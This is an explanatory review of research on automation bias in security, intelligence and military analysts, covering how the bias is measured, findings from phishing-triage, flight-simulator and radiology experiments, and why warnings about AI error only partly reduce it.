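# Automation bias in security analysts, and why warnings about AI error do not remove it

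## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, military targeting and computer security. For example, a security analyst might open an alert about a staff member's laptop that an AI tool has already labelled "harmless" and summarised as "routine software update". The log, one click away, shows a login from an unfamiliar country followed by a large upload of files to an outside server. The analyst finds the summary plausible and closes the alert without opening the log.

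An analyst who wrongly accepts a tool's label may never have opened the log, or may have opened it and given the label more weight than the login record. Both errors are automation bias, but they need different remedies. A reminder to look at the log doesn't help an analyst who has already read it and discounted it.

### The terms

Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, brought the term "automation bias" into use. The aviation industry was automating flight decks to reduce human error, and they argued that a decision aid (a system that recommends, classifies or alerts but leaves the decision to a person) also makes new errors possible. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, still quote the early description of the bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking",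 meaning that people use a mental shortcut instead of carefully looking for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes it as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, separates errors of commission, which are acting on automated advice that is wrong, from errors of omission, which are missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The laptop case is an error of commission, because the tool gave a verdict and the analyst acted on it. If the tool had raised no alert and the analyst had therefore never examined the laptop, the error would have been one of omission. The two are harder to separate in security work than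 in a cockpit, because a "harmless" label is advice and also removes the reason to look.

Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Diagnosing it therefore requires knowing how often the system fails. An analyst who checks one in fifty of a tool's verdicts on trivial alerts may be behaving sensibly if the tool almost never gets them wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

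People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is right or better than the alternative. This is harmful too. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Algorithm aversion |
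| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission | Appropriate reliance |

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sort their results into these four cells and caution that correcting one fault does not necessarily cause the other. A person who reliably rejects bad advice may accept good advice just as reliably, or may reject much of it.

### Who counts as a security analyst

The analyst with the laptop alert works in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Much of the job is triage, which means sorting alerts into those that need investigation and those that the analyst can close. Most alerts are benign, but confirming this involves copying addresses and device names from one system to another. AI tools now do much of this work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they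 built inside a university's operations centre. It takes a ticket, queries the logs, looks up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, traces the device to its owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product with a narrower job. It takes emails that employees report as suspicious, labels each one malicious or not, and gives a short reason.

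Intelligence analysts can rarely settle a question by checking a log. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over the sensing and sense-making that they cannot do first-hand. National-risk analysts, who assess threats to a whole country, belong in this group. Much of the AI assistance for these analysts is still only planned. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help with basic tasks, but not to do the analysts' thinking (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists drafting assessments, verifying findings and identifying trends among the intended uses. Verification deserves the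 most attention because it is the step at which a person would otherwise catch mistakes in the draft.

Military identification and warning staff decide what an aircraft, vehicle or radar track is and whether it is hostile, sometimes within seconds. The American Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite reporting that US Central Command used it extensively in the war against Iran, bringing information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two older systems. They see an organisational bias towards the machine in the Army's use of the Patriot missile system and towards the crew in the Navy's use of the Aegis combat system.

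In most of this work a person makes the final decision, and organisations often treat that person as the safeguard. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls this a false sense of security, because putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. The protection depends on how often the person catches the machine's errors, which an experiment can measure.

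### What the studies measure

Some studies of automation bias count the errors people make when the system's advice is wrong. Others measure how much people say they trust the system, or how often they agree with it.

Stated trust is easy to measure but predicts behaviour poorly. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The students underestimated how reliably the monitor announced events, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without a monitor missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

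Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The cadets scored slightly higher on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but followed wrong advice less than half as often.

Agreement with an assistant is not enough to show automation bias, even though it records what people did. Banstola and colleagues followed six analysts through 108 tickets. The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's draft text in 91 per cent of their closing reports and kept its verdict in 67 per cent. But nobody worked the same tickets without the assistant, and the researchers point out that its users were not independent evaluators of its accuracy. A kept verdict may be correct and carefully checked, correct and never checked, or wrong. Disagreement is no easier to interpret. On seven tickets, the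 assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgment.

To find bias, a study needs cases where the advice is wrong and the right answer is known, and it needs people who handle the same cases without the advice. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a decision aid labels 100 alerts and is wrong on 10 of them. Unaided analysts misjudge 2 of those 10, because some alerts would mislead anyone. A comparable group of analysts who see the aid's labels misjudge 6. The errors attributable to the advice are the difference between the groups:

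10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4

A study without the unaided group would attribute all 6 errors to automation bias, when the true figure is 4. The overestimate grows as the alerts get harder. If unaided analysts misjudged 5 of the 10, the advice would account for only 1 error, but the study would still report 6. Counting how often analysts agree with the aid is even less useful. If the aided analysts accept all 90 correct labels and the 6 wrong ones, they agree with the aid on 96 alerts, and that total doesn't show how many of the accepted labels were wrong.

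Bono's trial comes close to this design. He recruited 167 working analysts to sort queues of 25 reported emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts, a control group saw no AI output, and a third sorted a reordered queue without knowing that an AI had ordered it. Each queue contained one malicious email for which Bono had replaced the agent's correct verdict with a false "not malicious" and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed that email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the control group. The difference of 29 percentage points is attributable to the advice and is the right measure of automation bias. However, Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and he planted the errors himself, so the exact rate may not carry over to mistakes that the agent makes unprompted.

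The trial also shows that agreement with the agent can be a misleading measure of automation bias, because agreement rises too when correct advice prevents errors. When the agent correctly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict reached the same conclusion 86 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent in the control group. Among Skitka's students, those with the monitor missed far more of the events that it failed to announce, but responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, against 84 for those without it. Automation bias is measured in the cases where the system fails, so an aid can cause it and still improve overall accuracy.

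An unaided comparison group is not always possible. In Skitka's study, only students with a monitor could follow its false instructions, so she reports their commission errors, 3.92 out of a possible six, as a descriptive baseline without a comparison group. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used a judge-first procedure, in which participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile before seeing the system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Each person's first answer serves as the unaided comparison, and a switch to the wrong answer on the system's advice counts as bias. But people who have already examined the aircraft cannot use the advice as a substitute for examining it, so the design largely leaves out analysts who never open the log. The researchers acknowledge that it also could not measure errors of omission.

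The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which trials are counted. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those totals included trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made the error. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences in background, the estimates roughly doubled, to 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, while the ratio between the groups hardly changed.

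### Warning, AI education and failure exposure

Studies and policies often use "training" or "awareness" for interventions that have little in common. A warning is a short statement, before or during the work, that the system can be wrong or biased. In Skitka's study, the experimenters told students that the monitor was imperfect. In Banstola and colleagues' field study, analysts heard about the assistant's limitations and were instructed to treat its output as decision support. Bono's warning included an accuracy rate. He told analysts that about 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

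AI education teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how people over-trust them, and it can last from hours to years. West Point's programme is one of the longer examples, taking cadets from basic concepts to applied use over a degree. Cadets also get a good deal of other military training that the public does not, so it is hard to credit their results to the classes alone.

Failure exposure is training in which people encounter actual errors made by the system. An instructor might give analysts a practice queue containing verdicts that the tool got wrong in the past, then show them which ones they accepted. Practice that doesn't include such errors is not failure exposure. In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's experiment, for example, participants completed five practice rounds with feedback on their own aircraft identification, but they did so without a decision aid.

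An analyst who is warned learns that some verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. Education can teach the general pattern of errors, and failure exposure can show where a particular tool fails on a particular kind of alert. Some interventions fit more than one category. In a second experiment, Skitka told 144 students one of three things: that they could verify the monitor's directives, that they must verify them, or that people tend to make errors of omission and commission with such aids and can avoid them by checking. The third instruction was as brief as a warning but had some of the content of education. It was the only one to reduce errors of commission, and none of the three reduced errors of omission. Reviewers could draw quite different conclusions from this result depending on whether they classify the instruction as training or as a warning.

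## What studies of security analysts have found

Few studies have given working security analysts advice the researchers knew was wrong and then counted how many followed it. Bono's phishing trial is the clearest example of one that did. Most other studies of cybersecurity staff recorded what people said about AI tools or how often they agreed with the tools, and some tested students instead of analysts. In national security, most experiments examined how officials behave in a crisis that involves AI, not whether they accept a wrong recommendation.

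### The phishing trial

Of the 167 analysts in Bono's trial, 44 reported less than a year of experience as security analysts and 58 reported more than three years. Each analyst worked through a queue of 25 emails, judging each one malicious or harmless, and could not go back. For each email, they could open a folder with screenshots, the text of the message and a list of its links. Analysts in the group with the agent saw its verdict on the main screen and could read its reasoning in the folder. Bono paid participants up to $85 depending on their speed and accuracy. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

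The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails that Bono started with, so he created some. He took the false reasons from similar emails, so that a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, carried the explanation the agent had given for a genuine one. Besides the planted missed attack, every queue contained one false alarm he had made in a similar way. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer, depending on what the email was and how the agent had labelled it.

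| The email | The agent's label | Wrong answers from analysts who saw the label | Wrong answers from analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

The bottom row measures automation bias. Its percentages correspond to about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the label and 9 of the 52 who worked without AI. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, based on those counts, runs from about 12 to 46 percentage points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be far from the 29 points that Bono observed.

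Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because those who saw a false alarm were only slightly more likely to repeat it. The data don't support so firm a conclusion, because the same calculation for the false alarms gives a range from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 24 more, so there could still be a substantial effect. Analysts without AI also called these particular harmless emails malicious almost half the time. They had a reason to, since catching an attack earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless message.

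Seeing the agent's verdicts changed how analysts divided their time more than how much they spent overall. They took 53 per cent longer over each malicious email. They were about a quarter faster on harmless ones and 11 per cent faster overall, but both differences could be due to chance. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they must be minutes, because five malicious emails at 2.8 and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50, which matches his total for the queue.) He gives no separate time for the planted errors, so the trial can't show whether the analysts who missed the attack had skipped the evidence or had looked at it and still believed the verdict.

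Some of the 29-point gap may also come from the order of the queue. Analysts who saw the verdicts got the five emails labelled malicious first, and the planted missed attack was among the next twenty. The other nineteen were harmless, so an analyst might have come to expect harmless emails and read less carefully, whatever the label said. For analysts without AI, malicious emails were scattered randomly through the queue. Bono could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts with his third group, which had the reordered queue but no verdicts. But his published error rates compare only the group that saw verdicts with the group that had no AI.

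Bono gave the analysts an unusually precise warning: the "not malicious" verdicts were 95 per cent accurate and the "malicious" ones 80 per cent. Both rates were exactly right for their queue, yet nearly half of them accepted the wrong "not malicious" verdict. This shows that automation bias can persist despite an accurate warning. It does not show how much the warning helped, because everyone who saw the verdicts received it. A figure like 95 per cent may even reassure people more than it cautions them.

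In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the emails that it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with the clearances anyway. His own figures show a drawback, since analysts who did review the clearances caught 54 per cent of the missed attacks planted among them. Suppose that 50 reported emails include ten attacks, of which the agent flags eight. Analysts who see only the flagged emails would confirm about seven. Reading the 40 cleared emails as well would take roughly 70 minutes and find about one more attack, which may or may not be a good use of an analyst's time. Closing the emails automatically prevents analysts from committing errors of commission, but it turns every attack that the agent misses into an error of omission.

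### Students and simulated alerts

No other study of cybersecurity work has both planted errors and an unaided comparison group of working analysts. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, which they describe as exploratory, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity, but planted no errors. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any large language model (an AI system that generates text, such as those behind chatbots). Both groups did the same six tasks, which ranged from spotting phishing emails to matching defences with types of attack.

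The students with a language model were more accurate on the easy and medium tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 18 per cent of the unaided students and 88 per cent of the aided students recognised as harmless. The groups were so small that 18 per cent is two people. Some of the aided students presumably didn't answer, because 88 per cent isn't a possible result for ten people.

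Results on the hardest tasks were more mixed. The correct answer to one question was "threat intelligence sharing", in which organisations tell each other about attacks, but several students who could use AI chose a different defence. Pekaric and colleagues connect results like this with automation bias. However, they did not control what the models recommended, and students sometimes chose to work without one, so a wrong answer may have come from the model or from the student. The study therefore measured how accurate students were when AI was available, and it cannot separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes.

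Two further findings are suggestive at most. The first is that students did better if they scored higher on a six-question resilience scale, which measures how well people recover from stress. The link was much stronger among those with a language model (a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.56 for those without). Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people are better at judging a model's output. But the result is based on ten people whose resilience scores hardly differed, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points on a scale that runs from 6 to 30.

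The aided students' suggestions were also broader but more alike. When asked about password security, 90 per cent of them recommended password managers and 90 per cent recommended a second login step. Some unaided students proposed logging in by fingerprint or face, but no aided student did. If the pattern holds in larger samples, analysts who ask a model what to do may overlook options it leaves out. That would resemble an error of omission, although nobody in this study missed an attack because of it.

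In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted simulated alerts with help from an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. The researchers deliberately did not describe the tool as reliable or unreliable, so participants received no warning about its errors. They logged each decision, how long it took and whether it differed from the tool's recommendation, and occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning.

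Some participants accepted more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on, decided faster and described their later choices as obvious. Others lost confidence after an early bad recommendation and kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was performing well. Participants tended to keep whichever habit they had formed. They accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even some participants who had been sceptical.

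If these patterns are real, an analyst's first few days with a tool could matter more than anything in the briefing. After a run of correct verdicts, the analyst would learn to stop checking, regardless of the warning. But Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how often they followed misleading advice, and not all of the participants were professional analysts. They mainly describe agreement with the tool over time.

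The design also undercuts their explanation for the distrust. They attribute it to an early misleading recommendation, yet they state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool. Since everyone met the same early errors, the difference between the sceptics and the rest must have come from the participants themselves, such as whether they noticed the error or how much it bothered them. Testing the effect of early errors would require showing them to only some participants.

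Field studies have a different weakness, because the people who use a tool may not be typical. Banstola and colleagues offered their assistant only to analysts whom the operations centre's managers considered experienced, and its use was optional, so analysts who distrusted it could work without it. The rate at which these analysts kept its verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how newcomers, or analysts whose employers require the tool, would behave.

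### What practitioners report

Interviews can reveal pressures that a short experiment leaves out, though they can't measure automation bias. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student, interviewed 32 professionals, including threat-intelligence analysts, cybersecurity analysts and heads of security. The University at Buffalo School of Management summarises his results in *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, which it says an AI wrote and its staff edited. The interviewees had fewer alerts than before, but each came with confidence scores, evidence and reasoning that took effort to assess. Singh calls this "explanation load". He also found that trust in the tools rose after visible successes and fell after errors, so teams alternated between deferring to the tools and doubting them.

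Singh's interviewees cared whether a decision was right and whether they could defend it to auditors, regulators or lawyers. Their organisations handled disagreements between an analyst and the AI with second opinions, joint approvals and written justifications for overriding it. These rules help hold people accountable, but they could also encourage automation bias if overriding the AI requires a written justification and accepting its verdict takes only a click. An analyst who knows that the tool makes mistakes might still accept a doubtful verdict because it is easier to defend. The interviews don't establish that this happens, but they suggest a cause of over-reliance that a warning about AI error would not remove.

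*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examines how staff in security operations centres view language models. Participants were more concerned about over-reliance than about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Most wanted to keep a person involved in decisions. Many were still keen to adopt the models, citing competitive pressure.

The participants' main fear was attacks that a trusted model might miss, whereas earlier research on AI in operations centres recorded complaints about false alarms. For this reason, one expert wanted developers to tune the models to err towards false alarms. This fits Bono's results, where the clearest harm came from malicious emails that the agent had labelled harmless. However, worrying about over-reliance doesn't make someone less prone to it, and nobody has compared how worried analysts are with how often they follow wrong verdicts.

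### Image and text analysts

One set of experiments in intelligence work comes closer to measuring behaviour. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, tested experienced professionals on tasks similar to those of intelligence analysts. One group counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Another, made up of business analysts and editors from the intelligence agencies, counted the errors in written passages. In both tasks, an "AI agent" suggested an answer, which participants were free to ignore.

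The agent was fake, and its suggestions were random numbers spread around the true count, so they were right on average but often wrong individually. This let Hood measure accuracy, the distance between a person's answer and the true count, separately from reliance, the distance between their answer and the agent's suggestion. For example, if an image contained ten sedans, the agent suggested fourteen and the participant answered thirteen, the answer would be three away from the true count and one away from the suggestion.

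Hood varied how much the agent explained. Some participants received a single number, while others saw the output of six statistical models and figures showing which fitted best. Participants with the fuller output were more accurate and reported relying more on the agent, but their answers were no closer to its suggestions. Self-reported reliance was again a poor guide to behavior. In the experiment with written passages, Hood let some participants choose between the two formats. These participants were more accurate than those without a choice, whichever format they picked, and disliked the agent less.

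These experiments compared one format with another rather than aided work with unaided work, so they cannot show how many mistakes the advice caused. In Hood's other experiments, people recruited online saw a film's poster and an AI agent's recommendation, then decided whether to produce the film. Before a quiz, he gave some participants useful tips to make them feel expert and others useless tips to make them feel inexpert. Those who felt inexpert accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task. This could be relevant when an agency replaces a familiar tool, but the participants were members of the public, and their judgments had no correct answer.

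### National security decisions and the human in the loop

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has run several experiments on how AI affects people who make decisions in a crisis. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two of them, both about conflict in cyberspace. Participants with technical expertise were better at judging how useful and credible a piece of input was. Whyte takes this as a sign that training can overcome bias.

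That inference needs some caution, because expertise differs from training. People with technical expertise have usually chosen technical work and practised it for years, so they may differ from other participants in ways that a course would not reproduce. To show that training helps, a researcher would have to train some people and not others, then compare their judgments.

Whyte also found that technical expertise helped participants less when they believed a person was involved in the decision process, even though AI was still supplying input. They also became more willing to act on less information. For organisations that rely on human oversight, this is more troubling than Whyte's other result, because belief in a human check weakened the scrutiny that expertise otherwise provided.

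For example, a junior analyst in an operations centre might accept an AI tool's verdict without opening the log, expecting a senior colleague to look at anything serious. The senior colleague might then see a person's name on the ticket and assume that someone has read the log. Both would have approved the verdict without checking it. Whyte's participants judged how credible an input was and whether they had enough information to act. These judgements are closer to stated trust than to a count of errors, and he did not test a chain of reviews like this one. Still, his result suggests that the label "reviewed by an analyst" can make the next reader less careful, and warnings about AI error rarely cover that risk.

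In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) studied AI as a threat by asking participants to respond to a foreign government that was interfering in an election. Depending on the group, the attackers were human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or an AI program directing the whole operation. Whyte's abstract describes the participants as national security decision-makers from across the United States. VCU's Wilder School of Government, where he teaches, reports that he recruited almost 700 people who work in emergency management or homeland security, some of them from Britain, Germany and Slovenia. How widely the results apply depends partly on which description is right.

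Most participants who faced the AI-directed attack became more hesitant. They doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. A small group, who thought that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, instead took risks that went against what they had learned.

The two accounts also differ on when training helped. According to VCU Wilder School, experience and education affected how people responded to AI-assisted attackers but made no difference when an AI directed the attack. In his abstract, Whyte instead reports that training had less influence on people who saw AI as a full replacement for their work. These findings could both be true. An agency could address the first problem by practising a wider range of scenarios. The second would require changing what some staff believe about AI, and Whyte argues that raising awareness alone won't be enough.

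The experiment suggests that general beliefs about AI can weaken the effect of professional training, and AI education would have to counter those beliefs too. It does not measure automation bias, because no participant received a recommendation from an AI system on their own side and so none could accept a wrong one. The hesitation is not algorithm aversion either, since there was no advice to reject.

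Whyte's later research, *Bolts from the blue*, does put AI on the participants' side. The VCU Wilder School describes two large simulations in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI authorized to make decisions itself. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis.

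This is a reason not to assume that officials are naturally wary of AI. They were wary when the system had unusual authority, but their wariness largely disappeared when it gave advice, which is how most organisations plan to use AI. However, ordinary behaviour can include good or poor checking, and hesitation and requests for intelligence don't show whether someone would follow a wrong recommendation. Whyte concludes that exposure to AI will not solve the problem alone, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

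### The experiment that is missing

There is good evidence that working analysts doing phishing triage miss more attacks when an AI tool has labelled the attacks harmless, even after an accurate warning about the tool's error rate. No comparable measurement exists for analysts who investigate suspicious logins, write intelligence assessments or identify radar tracks. The West Point experiment measured errors after wrong advice on aircraft identification, but its military participants were cadets, not serving staff.

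*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on how tools should display their confidence to analysts, says few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions. Some designers avoid the problem by having the tool give no verdict. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant for investigating network intrusions presented evidence for and against each kind of attack without recommending an answer. This design may be sensible, but it means the study could not test whether analysts accept wrong recommendations. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes comparing senior and junior analysts with and without a language model, under time pressure, while varying what the model shows them.

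Even that experiment would leave the effect of warnings unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign working analysts to receive a warning, AI education, exposure to AI failures or no preparation. They would then give all four groups the same wrong AI verdicts and compare them with a fifth group working without AI. They would also need to record whether each analyst opened the evidence.

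Recruiting enough analysts would be hard. Suppose a warning reduced the share who miss a planted attack from 46 per cent, as in Bono's trial, to 30 per cent. If each analyst was given one such attack, a study would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Bono's trial had 56 in the group that saw the agent's verdicts. Planting several errors in each queue would allow a study to use fewer analysts, but participants might then notice how often the tool fails and check it more than they would at work.

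## The case that warnings leave the bias largely intact

People who doubt that warnings do much have no controlled test of warnings on working security analysts, so they rely on a theory of attention and on experiments with pilots, students and physicians. They argue that users over-trust an automated system because they have more to look at than they can attend to, and a long run of correct output suggests what they can skip. On this view, users already know that the system can fail, so a warning doesn't address the cause.

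### How checking declines

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the fullest version of this argument in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They describe a loop that starts with a run of correct output. An analyst with a new triage tool might at first open the log behind every "harmless" label and find that the labels are right. These checks take time from other work, so the analyst starts to open fewer logs, which at this stage is a sensible response to the evidence.

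When the tool mislabels an attack and the analyst doesn't open that log, the ticket closes just as it would have for a correct label. The attack may surface weeks later in another team's investigation, or never. To the analyst, the mistake looks like another success, which is a reason to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to "learned carelessness", in which people who take shortcuts without bad consequences come to see the shortcuts as safe. Noticing a failure encourages more checking, but people who check less notice fewer failures.

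An analyst who opens fewer logs gets less feedback about the tool's errors. Suppose that a tool labels 200 alerts harmless each day and is wrong about two of them, and that the analyst recognises every attack in the logs she opens. If she opens every log, she finds two errors a day. If she opens a quarter of them, she finds one error every two days on average, and if she opens one in twenty, she finds one every two working weeks and misses about 19 others. The tool's error rate hasn't changed, and a careful tally of errors per log opened would still come to about 1 per cent. But she is more likely to remember how long it has been since she last found an error.

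A warning gives this analyst no extra time. If each log takes two minutes, opening all 200 would take 400 minutes of an eight-hour shift. She may resolve to be more careful, but she would have to take the time from other work, and every correct label she confirms makes checking seem less worthwhile.

If competition for attention is the cause, people should monitor a system well when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman found this pattern in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers in their flight simulation watched an automated system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. Those who also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand missed many of the system's failures, while those who only had to watch the engine display caught nearly all of them.

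Skitka's first experiment supports the argument that automation bias doesn't come from ignorance of the automation's flaws. After the flights, all 40 students with the automated monitor remembered that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of these students, 37 remembered that the monitor was not, and the other three still estimated that it had sometimes failed. Yet 23 per cent of the students obeyed all six of the monitor's false instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted each one.

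Her data also complicate the case, because students who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer errors (correlations between −0.28 and −0.44). One sentence in her report states the reverse, but the measure was students' estimate of how often the monitor failed, and the correlations are negative. If expecting more failures made students more careful, a warning that changed their beliefs might help. But the causation could equally run the other way, because students who checked more would have seen more failures. Errors were more strongly linked to feeling that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task, and to believing that following it made responses more accurate. A warning that the monitor can fail addresses neither directly, since a fallible aid can still improve accuracy overall.

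The theory fits some kinds of security work better than others. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do for an analyst in a busy operations centre. But nearly half the analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a planted error even though they had only one queue of emails to work through. His payments rewarded speed, however, which discouraged spending long on any one email. In their 2017 review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera offer a broader explanation, having found automation bias in people doing only one task when the advice was hard to verify. On that view, an analyst who must piece together records from four systems to test one verdict may be overloaded even with no other work.

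Analysts may also open the log without reading it properly. Parasuraman and Manzey include cases in which people look at contradictory evidence but don't take it in, because their attention is elsewhere or they already expect a particular answer. An analyst could therefore follow a rule to open every log, have records that show it, and still miss the foreign login.

### Why steady accuracy makes errors harder to catch

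Lyell and Coiera also reviewed evidence that people make more errors with aids whose accuracy stays steady than with aids whose accuracy varies. In the classic demonstration, a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, some volunteers used an automated system that was equally reliable throughout, while others used one that alternated between more and less reliable periods. Volunteers with the steady system missed most of its failures, while those with the variable one caught most of them.

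Suppose two triage tools each mislabel ten attacks a year. One spreads its mistakes evenly over the year, so an analyst who checks a few logs a day may not find any for months. The other makes all ten in the week after a software update. An analyst who finds one will probably open more logs that week and may find several others. The second tool is no more accurate, but its failures are easier to discover, and discovering them interrupts the drift towards less checking.

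A more dependable tool may therefore make each remaining error more dangerous, but it can still be the safer choice. If a tool makes 20 errors and analysts miss 30 per cent of them, six attacks get through. If an improved version makes five errors and analysts miss 60 per cent, only three get through, even though analysts are twice as likely to miss each error. This advantage can shrink if attackers learn what the tool mislabels, because they can then send more of it.

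Supporters of the attention theory can point out that both groups in the 1993 study could have known in principle that the system was fallible, but only one was repeatedly reminded of it. The finding only partly supports their case, because the volunteers with the variable system had the same competing tasks and still caught most of its failures. Workload alone did not make good monitoring impossible, and experience of the system's failures changed how people used their limited attention. This is why some researchers favour training with real failures over warnings.

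### Experts and practice

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which affected both individuals and teams.

A more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues illustrates how far expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in that field. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

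| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reject a wrong suggestion and reach the right rating, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Moderate experience made hardly any difference. If security work is similar, an operations centre can't assume that a year or two on the job will protect its analysts from automation bias.

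The differences in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, which probably raised scores, rather than with unaided readings. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a usable product's would be. The experiment is evidence that expertise doesn't remove the bias, but it did not test the effect of warnings, because it didn't vary what the radiologists heard about AI error. It also didn't vary the opening run of correct suggestions.

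### Instructions in the flight simulator

Skitka's second experiment directly tested the effect of instructions. Her 144 students formed 96 crews, half with one student and half with two, and each crew flew four simulated flights. The monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six false directives. The experimenters again told everyone that the monitor was not perfectly reliable, but the rest of their instructions differed between groups.

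| What the experimenters added | Average errors of commission, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the monitor's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

The lesson about over-reliance cut errors of commission by about a third. Supporters of the attention theory can point out that students who had just learned about this exact mistake, and how to avoid it, still made it 43 per cent of the time. Someone more hopeful about education would reply that a third is a good result for a few sentences of instruction. The reduction should inform an organisation's decision about whether to spend ten minutes on such a lesson, but if it is deciding whether a person can be the only safeguard, it should consider the 43 per cent error rate that remained.

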